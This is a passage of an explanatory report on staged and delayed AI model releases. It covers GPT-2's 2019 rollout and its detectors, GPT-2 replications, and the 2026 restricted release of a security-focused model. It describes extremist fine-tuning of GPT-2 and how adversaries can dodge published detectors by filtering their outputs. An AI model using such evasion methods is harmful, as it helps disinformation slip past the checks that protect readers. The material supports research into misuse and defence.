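# What delayed and staged AI model releases produced during the delay, 2019–2026

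## What a release delay is and how to judge what it achieved

A release delay is a period in which an AI developer has a finished or nearly finished model and keeps it from some or all of the public. A developer can release a model by running it as a service for outsiders or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. OpenAI spread the release of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to chosen organisations in April 2026 and released a model of that class to the public in June. Both companies gave safety as a reason for the delay, saying that the model might help someone do harm and that a pause would give people time to prepare.

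A long delay can achieve less than a short one, depending on what people did with the time. That is much harder to establish than the length of the delay, which is fairly easy to look up.

### The kinds of delay

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can examine, to systems whose weights, code and training data are all public. Most delays fall between the two.

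In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and leaves time between steps to study the effects. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes. Solaiman describes the intervals as time to watch what malicious users do and to research possible harms. There is no standard interval, and she estimates that serious research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can cut the delay short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it published the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

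Restricted access means that only approved people or organisations may use a model. How firmly the restriction holds depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce rules, monitor users and cut them off, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls "structured access". A developer that lets approved users download the model has to trust them with it. Solaiman calls this kind of restriction unreliable because a user can send the file to a colleague, though she thinks it still poses some obstacle.

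Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and faults before the public gets it. It often includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Outsiders may not notice this kind of delay, because the developer may not have announced the model.

Indefinite withholding has no release date. Solaiman's examples of fully closed systems are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the companies described publicly but did not let outsiders use. Indefinite withholding can be distinguished from a very slow staged release only in hindsight, because a developer can change its mind. A single model may also go through more than one kind of delay, such as months of testing followed by restricted access, before general release.

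### Why time might help

The usual argument for delay assumes that a dangerous ability will spread whatever one developer does. On that assumption, holding a model back only postpones the spread, and the extra time has value only if someone uses it to put protections in place.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). It is the time between the most advanced models gaining an ability and everyone having access to it, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her strongest argument for thinking in these terms is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming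 chip only a couple of years later. An attacker who wants help with a particular weapon needs only a model that is good enough, so rules that limit access must cover more people and more machines every year. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner would rather use the buffer to build defences. Her examples include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, building new abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She adds that these are sketches and that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Developers can lengthen a buffer by pushing back the date on which an ability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by spotting the ability sooner, for instance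 through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Withholding a model is therefore only one way to gain time. Toner also grants that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast or if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share her premise but are less sympathetic to limits on access. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask governments to put resilience first, which means acting before harm occurs so that a shock does less damage. Their strongest reason is that limiting access has a single point of failure. A leak, a broken safeguard or an adversary that trains its own model undoes the protection, and the effort spent on control has drawn attention away from the places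 that get attacked.

They add that a model often cannot tell harmful use from harmless use. A request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer and from a fraudster, because each step of the fraud is innocent on its own and only the combination is malicious. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraudulent email whichever model wrote it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued a year earlier that controlling who gets an AI system becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

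By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were estimating in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that publicly available systems trail the frontier by a few months at most. The UK AI Security Institute has measured a slightly longer lag. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the institute found in July 2026 that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

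Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a short delay can help defenders prepare. They object that early-access schemes for security work leave out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which have the weakest defences. They disagree with Toner less than the titles suggest, since all three expect dangerous abilities to spread and want most of the protective work done outside the model. They differ over how much effort the delay itself deserves, which depends on whether a few months are enough to build anything that lasts and whether defenders would do the same work without a head start.

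There is reason to think a head start matters in software security, because defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and strike, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a race in weekly rounds. Each step has a fixed chance of success per round, so its expected time in weeks is one divided by that chance, and the expected time for a whole sequence of steps is the sum of their expected times.

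Their estimated chances give the following rough times for a single flaw:

| Who has the newest model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Neither side | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Defender only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Who finishes first changes only if the defender alone gets early access. Withholding the model from everyone leaves the two sides as they were. The figures deserve little trust, since Landolt and colleagues took the probabilities from a panel of experts simulated by a language model. The researchers also left out installation, which in their own model takes another nine weeks to reach every user. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures, and it is a reason to prefer restricting access to an AI model over withholding it entirely when the danger is of this type.

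### What an interval can yield

A delay can produce misuse evidence, meaning observed cases of harmful use or experiments that measure how much a model would help someone do harm. It can also produce model safeguards, which are protections in the model or the service around it, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests. And it can give people time to build outside defences, such as software fixes, changed bank procedures or new laws.

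Safeguards, software repairs and evidence of misuse differ in how useful they remain after a delay ends. A safeguard protects against misuse of one model, but not against misuse of an equally capable rival model that lacks it. If the model's weights are public, a skilled user can remove the safeguard, although Commey points out that it may still deter casual misusers. A repaired program stays repaired even if the model leaks. Evidence of misuse protects people only once someone acts on it, and it is hard to collect because tighter restrictions on a model leave less real misuse to observe. If a model is fully withheld, the evidence has to come from experiments.

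The distinction also matters for reading what developers report. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic product manager attributed the timing of that release to greater confidence in the company's safeguards. This explanation concerns the model and the service around it, and does not cover how much progress defenders elsewhere had made.

### When the delay really ended

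The effective delay runs from the start of the restriction until the model is generally released, it leaks, or someone else publicly releases a roughly equal system, whichever comes first. For Stable Diffusion's weights it was 12 days, regardless of the schedule Stability AI had planned. The length also depends on which starting date is used. According to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held Mythos back for four months. Only about nine weeks passed, however, between the announcement of restricted access and the first public release.

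"Roughly equal" is the hard part of the definition. Commey makes the comparison depend on the task and the user. One model may match another at finding flaws but fall well short at carrying out an intrusion. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency can arrange but a small hospital cannot. A restriction can therefore leave poorly funded defenders waiting for the official release while well-funded attackers steal the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent.

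Even a long effective delay may contain very little useful time. Commey counts a head start only when defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ per year, attackers obtain substitutes at an average rate λ per year, and the planned delay lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

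If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the delay lasts one year, the chance is 11 per cent. An indefinite delay would barely raise it, because the ceiling is μ / (μ + λ), or one in nine. Speeding up the defenders would help much more than extending the delay. The formula assumes that both sides' rates stay constant and that nothing leaks from the chosen defenders, so the chance is probably somewhat lower for real delays.

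### Whether the result needed the delay

The counterfactual test is whether protective work done during the effective delay would have happened anyway. Companies repair software every week, so a count of repairs made during a delay includes the routine ones.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model to a group of defenders 60 days before anyone else. They repair 10 flaws a day with the model and would have repaired 4 without it. After 60 days they have made 600 repairs, but they would have made 240 of those anyway, so the gain from early access is (10 − 4) × 60 = 360. If a rival releases an equal system to the public after 16 days, the defenders could work at the faster rate from then on without special access. The gain is then only (10 − 4) × 16 = 96, even though the developer keeps its restriction for another 44 days. If nobody uses the early access, the gain is zero however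 long the delay lasts.

This sum omits repairs completed after the delay ends. For example, a flaw that a defender finds on day 59 may not be repaired until day 80. The sum can also overstate the benefit of the delay, because defenders who had no early access may later find and fix the same flaws. In that case, the gain was that the repairs came some weeks sooner. The sum also gives every flaw equal weight, so one that lets a stranger take over a bank's servers counts the same as one that crashes a calculator.

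The calculation also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The figure of 4 repairs a day is for defenders who don't have the model. If the developer had released it to everyone on the first day, defenders would still have made 10 repairs a day, and a count of repairs would show no gain from the delay. Any benefit would come from attackers not having the model in the meantime, which is the effect Landolt and colleagues describe. Evidence of that benefit would have to come from the record of attacks.

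In real cases, the second number, the 4 a day, is seldom known. The closest thing to a measurement is for Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms barred from it, but its data do not show whether users installed the repairs. For most other delays, the only evidence is circumstantial, such as whether the work had begun before the restriction or whether people without access were doing the same thing at the same time.

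### Checking the stated reason

Developers have other reasons to wait. A model may cost too much to run for millions of users, need more computing capacity than the company has, or still make too many mistakes. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also attracts a lot of publicity. Commey adds that restricting access protects a company's subscription income, its data about users and its control over products that others build on the model, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Open release can serve private interests just as well, for instance by lowering the price of a competitor's product, so he treats a developer's preference for either approach as a poor guide to which is better.

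In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June 2026), Ben Thompson responds to cynics who ask why Anthropic would release a public version of Mythos at all if it is so dangerous. He finds the company's actions understandable but thinks the way it justifies them feeds the cynics' suspicion.

A delay can produce useful results even if the developer had mixed motives for it. The 360 extra repairs in the invented example would be worth just as much if the developer was really waiting for more chips. The motives do affect how far to believe a company's account of why a delay began and why it ended when it did. Part of that account can be checked. Commey recommends that developers tie early access for defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested repairs and coverage of the open-source code that other software relies on. If a developer names such milestones in advance and releases the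 model once defenders have met them, that gives some support to its claim that it delayed for safety. If it releases the model with the milestones unmet, or never named any, the other explanations need a closer look.

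## GPT-2 in 2019: the release schedule and what OpenAI and its partners found

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues text by predicting one word at a time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up.

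GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in roughly the same style, but it was unreliable. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects covered heavily on the web, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, which produced a version that could write reviews with a chosen star rating.

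OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and write spam and phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, so OpenAI mainly worried that a machine would make it cheaper. This was a forecast in February, when OpenAI reported no cases of misuse and no measurement of how much the model would help anyone do these things.

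### From withholding to four steps

OpenAI at first said that it was not releasing the trained model, and published a version with about a twelfth of the parameters. It had not yet announced a staged release. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the training data. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It also conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion.

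OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same announcement. It would now publish the four sizes one after another, and in the meantime share the two largest privately with researchers working on society's preparedness for language models. When OpenAI published the last and largest size in November, it referred to its "original staged release plan", but that plan dated from May.

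| Month in 2019 | Size made public | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Text samples from all four sizes and a first attempt at detection |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models and a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector and an updated report |

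(Documents from early 2019 give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. OpenAI had miscounted, and the models are the same.)

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the small first release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI explained its decision at each step more loosely. In May 2019 it listed factors it had weighed, including how easily each model size produced coherent text, how soon others would copy the model, signs of real use and demand from people with good purposes. It judged the 355-million model riskier than the first one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar.

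OpenAI attached no thresholds to these factors, so an outsider could not know in advance which result would stop the next release. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings could change this. By November, other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI still followed its schedule to the end, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

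### How convincing readers found the text

Four universities and institutes partnered with OpenAI to study both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University surveyed people to find out whether they believe what GPT-2 writes. Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the surveys in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020).

The first survey began in July 2019 with a real New York Times story about North Korea's protest over a seized cargo ship. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two and let it write the rest, then discarded the worst results by hand to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some time to spare. The smaller models produced many stories that had to be discarded, including one that drifted into a long passage about Easter cake. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of respondents had found the synthetic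 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real Times articles. OpenAI said that this result, along with similar research elsewhere, made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The first survey was a poor way to compare model sizes because the researchers had tested them on different dates, with prompts of different lengths, and had picked the stories themselves. In October they ran a better comparison. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and nobody picked which stories to use. A short program deleted text such as newsletter adverts and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small paid tasks, each read a different story and rated how credible, believable and accurate it was, and how clearly it explained the event.

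Stories from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, those from the 774-million model 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. Kreps and colleagues also compared the full distribution of ratings for each pair of models. The ratings for the 355-million model differed clearly from those for the other two, but the two larger models did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.96, meaning that chance alone would nearly always produce a gap at least that big).

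OpenAI took the small gain in credibility between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model as a reason to release the full model. A propagandist could already use the smaller public model and would gain little credibility from the full one, so publishing it should add little harm. Cornell's work could support caution in August because its figures showed how convincing the text was at all, and could support release in November because OpenAI's argument was then about how much more convincing the full model would make it.

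The argument depends on the August release because it compares the full model with the largest one already public. A developer who always makes that comparison could publish a series of increasingly capable models without any single step looking large. The argument also uses credibility as a proxy for danger in general. OpenAI itself thought that misuse would become more likely as outputs became more reliable and coherent, and a model that needs fewer attempts per usable article saves a propagandist work even if readers find the finished articles equally believable. The October survey covers part of this, since nobody had removed the bad stories. But it covers only short news articles in English, and a survey with groups of 200 can easily miss a small difference.

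The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The October survey included no genuine article, so the 6.91 can't be compared with a score for real news. The respondents were also younger than the American public and much more likely to have a degree. In another of the Cornell experiments, graduates were less credulous, so a more typical sample might have found the stories more credible. Kreps and McCain later wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could spot grammatical and factual errors in synthetic stories and still conclude that the stories were authentic.

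The flattening between two sizes of GPT-2 was also weak evidence about later models. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, reports a study in which people preferred AI-generated debate answers to those politicians had given.

The Cornell study was only partly independent of OpenAI. The researchers got early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and the third author, Miles Brundage, worked for OpenAI and had helped write its May update on the release. Kreps paid for the research from her own funds, and the data and code are public, so others can check the analysis. Still, OpenAI chose who could study the unreleased model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should make such choices, partly so that nobody suspects researchers of softening their results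 to keep access.

### Extremist text, bias and the search for misuse

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California, studied how extremists could use GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each position.

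The experiment suggested that fine-tuning the model to produce extremist propaganda was feasible, but it did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or whether extremists would bother to make it. The result is directly relevant to the decision to publish weights, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without asking the developer. OpenAI reported the result in the same statement that released the full model, and did not explain there why the small increase Cornell found should matter more. One possible reason is that extremists could already fine-tune the three smaller models.

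The Middlebury researchers also found that automatic detectors did poorly on their synthetic texts but could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. A weak detector is more useful when it is run on many texts from one source. Suppose a detector flags 60 per cent of synthetic posts and 30 per cent of human ones. The result for a single post is weak evidence, but if the detector flags about 60 of an account's last 100 posts, a human author is unlikely, unless that person's style happens to trigger it.

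OpenAI probed the model for gender, racial and religious bias by giving it prompts and reading the continuations. It described these probes as qualitative and not comprehensive, and the University of Oregon was developing a more systematic set. OpenAI used its results to write a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's faults. According to the card, the probes showed no statistically significant difference between the 774-million-parameter model and the full one, so users should be equally careful with both. OpenAI reported no attempt to remove the biases it found.

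OpenAI watched public online forums for signs of real misuse, including those where people organise disinformation and harassment. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's full report on the release, sorts the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier is people with little of either, who may be ideologically motivated or simply curious. The middle tier is people who can program reasonably well and might build, say, a spam generator. The highest tier is groups with money, expertise and long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers.

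OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. It saw no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by the May release. OpenAI thought press coverage of its February announcement had prompted the discussion. In its November statement, OpenAI summarized the overall result as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

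OpenAI acknowledged that this rules out little. State-backed groups are the most capable and the hardest to observe, and the company knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It also said that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined group could build its own model. Forum monitoring picks up only people who talk about a tool, so it would have missed a spammer who used GPT-2 and told nobody. And for most of the nine months, forum users who wanted to misuse an official GPT-2 had only the small or medium version to try. The absence of reports was therefore fairly good evidence that amateurs had not taken up the smaller models in large numbers, but weak evidence about what would follow the release of the largest.

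### How the detector worked

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, email services and social networks could filter it, and publishing the model would be less risky. In May, OpenAI made a first attempt with a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the text had been sampled. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user decides how to draw from them. "Top-k 40" sampling draws only from the 40 most likely words, which usually makes the text smoother but leaves out rarer words that people use. OpenAI reported accuracy in the mid-90s, in percent, on this text. When any word could be drawn, accuracy fell to between the mid-70s and the high 80s, depending on the model's size.

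OpenAI built the November detector on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that reads text but does not generate it. It fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa to distinguish text generated by the full GPT-2 from pages in WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector* explains that the generated text came from both unrestricted sampling and "nucleus" sampling, which draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set total. OpenAI expected a detector trained on both to work better on text from sampling methods it had not seen. The detection rate on text from the full model was about 95 per cent.

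Larger models write text that is harder to detect, and a detector trained on a small model's output does badly on a large model's. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that a detector trained on output from the 124-million-parameter model recognised nucleus samples from the full model with about 79 per cent accuracy. Training on the full model's own output raised this to 96 per cent. OpenAI therefore wanted samples from the largest model, and someone who had only the small February release could not have built an equally good detector.

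But training on output from the 774-million-parameter model, which anyone could have generated from August onwards, gave nearly the same result, about 95.7 per cent. The largest model's text was needed mainly for testing, because without it nobody could have known that a detector trained on the next size down would work so well.

### Why 95 per cent is too little

An accuracy of 95 per cent is too low for a filter because people wrote most texts on the internet in 2019, and even a small error rate across so many human texts produces many false alarms.

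Take 10,000 texts, of which 1 in 100 is synthetic, and a detector that is wrong about 5 per cent of texts of either kind. It catches 95 of the 100 synthetic texts. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 human texts, which is 495. Of the 590 texts it flags, only 95 are synthetic:

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent.

Five out of six accusations would be false. In a test with equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, the same detector would be right about 95 per cent of the texts it flagged, so a good laboratory score says little about how it would perform on a social network. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The same 10,000 texts show why:

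| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

These figures apply to an adversary who makes no effort to evade detection. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made detection less accurate, and the University of Texas at Austin, another partner, was studying by how much. An adversary can also generate many texts, run them through the published detector and use only those that pass. OpenAI knew that publishing the detector would help people do this but published it anyway to support research. It wanted people to combine the detector with human judgment, public education and information about where a text came from, such as the behaviour of the account that posted it.

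### Which results needed the model withheld

The same researchers could have done the Cornell surveys, the Middlebury experiment and the bias probes if OpenAI had published everything in February, and others could have joined them without a non-disclosure agreement. But their work could not have influenced the release decision, because nobody can recall published weights. The delay mainly contributed to these studies by letting them take place before that decision was final, though only Cornell's result visibly affected what OpenAI did.

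OpenAI built its detector on RoBERTa, which Facebook did not publish until July 2019, so it could not have released this detector with the model in February. Because of the delay, the public never had the official full model without the detector. But OpenAI published both on the same day, so email services and social networks had no time to install the detector before the model was out. The detector was also too inaccurate for them to rely on.

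The collection of text samples had come out six months earlier. It contained 250,000 samples for each of the four model sizes and each of two sampling methods, about two million in all, plus human-written pages for comparison and some output from the version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Outsiders could use it to study detection and bias in a model they could not run. It was useful mostly because OpenAI was withholding the model. People with the weights can generate their own samples, although a common set still makes results easier to compare.

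The model-sharing agreement is a non-commercial contract under which one organisation can let another study an unreleased model. OpenAI published the text so that others could reuse it. The agreement would have been unnecessary if the weights had been public. Its value depends on whether developers use it in later cases of restricted access.

The work on publication norms, meaning shared expectations about when and how to publish risky research, probably also depended on OpenAI withholding the full model, though this is harder to show. OpenAI had named a discussion of these norms as one of its aims in February, and an ordinary release would have given people much less to argue about. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, co-hosted a dinner on the subject with OpenAI, and the two later began a joint project. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language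 models, and the makers of Grover, a similar text generator, also staged their own releases.

The monitoring depended on the staged release, which let OpenAI see what people did with a small model before making an irreversible decision about a larger one. Neither a full release in February nor complete secrecy would have allowed this. If amateurs had quickly turned the 124-million-parameter model into a spam tool, OpenAI could still have withheld the other three sizes.

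OpenAI added no safeguard to the model itself during the nine-month delay. Kreps and McCain say in their Brookings article that OpenAI delayed the full release partly to put appropriate safeguards in place. But OpenAI reported no change to the model between February and November, and it released the weights without a filter or trained refusals. Users who downloaded the full GPT-2 in November got a warning about its biases, but they could still use it for everything OpenAI had feared in February.

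## GPT-2 in 2019: outside researchers, copies of the model and the dispute over the delay

OpenAI had four research partners for GPT-2. Other researchers had only what the public had, which was the model sizes already released and a large collection of text samples. Those who wanted more had to train a large model themselves. Some researchers built detectors from the public material and others trained rivals to GPT-2, and both groups had results within about four months of the February announcement.

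### Spotting machine text with the smallest model

GLTR (the Giant Language model Test Room) is a free web tool that helps readers judge whether a machine wrote a text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built it on the smallest GPT-2 and on BERT, a Google language model. In the GPT-2 version, the model ranks every possible next word by probability at each point in the text, and the tool finds where the actual word falls in that ranking. It colours the word green if it is in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise.

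Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow because people who generate text usually restrict the model to likely words to keep it fluent. Human writers choose unlikely words more often. In the samples that Gehrmann and colleagues compared, human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. Their main example was a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, generated by the full, withheld GPT-2. It had very few red words and no purple ones, so the small public model could be used to detect text from a model about twelve times its size.

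They tried the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five more with them. Two texts in each round came from the New York Times, two from GPT-2 and one from Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for writing up local sports and elections. The students were right 54.2 per cent of the time without the colours and 72.3 per cent with them.

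The first score was lower than the 60 per cent a student would have got by calling every text fake, since three of every five were synthetic. Some of the 18-point improvement may have come from practice, because every student used the colours in the second round, after judging five texts without them, and no comparison group did the second round without the tool. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a forger could make the model use rarer words, though this would make the text less coherent.

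### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, described their own large model, Grover, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover had the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version was the same size as GPT-2's, but they trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. A user supplies a headline, a date and the web address of a newspaper to imitate, and Grover writes the article. It can then invent an author and improve the headline. Grover was easier to steer towards a chosen message than GPT-2, which could only continue an opening passage. Paid readers rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. Grover was arguably a more dangerous tool for producing fake news than the model OpenAI was withholding.

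Grover's developers built it to study detection. They adapted a copy of the model to label articles as human or machine-written, using 5,000 examples of each. They reported that this copy told Grover's articles from human-written ones with 92 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for the best existing detectors. They concluded that a generator is the best defence against its own output, and that keeping generators private would leave people with little recourse against attacks.

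That comparison mixes the type of detector with its size. The largest Grover detector had 1.5 billion parameters, and none of its rivals had more than 355 million. The detailed results for articles by the largest Grover separate the two:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |

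At roughly equal size Grover was still ahead, but by nine to twelve points.

A generator has an advantage in detecting its own text because of how people sample from it. Zellers and colleagues mostly used nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely words. Suppose the remaining words make up 96 per cent of the probability. If the model's probabilities match human usage, a human writer stays within that range for n words in a row with probability 0.96ⁿ, or about 1.7 per cent for 100 words and 0.03 per cent for 200. A long article that never leaves the range is therefore almost certainly synthetic, but a detector can only identify this pattern if its own probabilities are close to the generator's. Sampling without the cutoff doesn't prevent detection, because an occasional unlikely word disrupts the words after it and the text drifts away from normal English.

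Later results weakened the argument that detecting generated text requires access to the generator. OpenAI's November detector used RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and still caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's output. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) treats findings with RoBERTa as contradicting the Grover team's claim. Training such a detector requires many samples of the generator's text but not its weights, and OpenAI had published many GPT-2 samples in May.

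However, a defender facing an unknown adversary may have only a handful of examples. Zellers and colleagues also tested their detector with between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover, and it did no better than guessing. When they added articles from the next size down, accuracy rose to around 78 per cent. This is a good argument for publishing a smaller generator, which a staged release already does.

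### The copies

The Grover team also released its work in steps. It published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that more than 30 teams had received it. He thought the model posed little danger because it cost only $35,000 to train and a serious adversary would build something bigger. The vetting was light. Shevlane reports in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on interviews with the people involved, that Zellers searched the web for the names of people who emailed him.

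Researchers copied GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had restricted access to it. According to Shevlane, OpenAI had offered the Washington researchers only a demonstration version of a middle-sized GPT-2, without the weights or control over sampling. They couldn't do their research with that, so they trained their own model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access.

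In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was the first to announce that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him computing power that he later valued at around $43,000. Gokaslan, who had similar help, told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that showed off its chips, because anyone building on such work commercially would have to rent the chips.

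Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, talked to Leahy about possible misuse but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then conceded to Leahy that GPT-2 would do little harm. But he argued that developers of more dangerous systems would one day need time to make them safe, and that researchers should get used to giving them that time. Leahy agreed immediately and kept his model private.

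Leahy's model performed poorly. He reported in his *Addendum* that its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. Withholding it therefore did little to prolong the delay, though he thought others could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

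On 20 August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, the Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen put their replication online. Its perplexity scores were generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version.

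Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted Grover's published code and changed few of its settings. So code released to help defenders also shortened the delay. They put the cost of one training run at about $50,000. In their original post they had given $500,000, the value of all the free Google computing they used. They had trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000.

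Larger models followed. In August, NVIDIA described Megatron, which had 8.3 billion parameters, and published its code but not its weights. In September, the software company Salesforce published the code and weights for CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Users can choose the style of CTRL's text, including that of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Many researchers had thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL largely removed that obstacle. The Grover team released its largest generator the same month, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

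### An effective delay of 27 weeks

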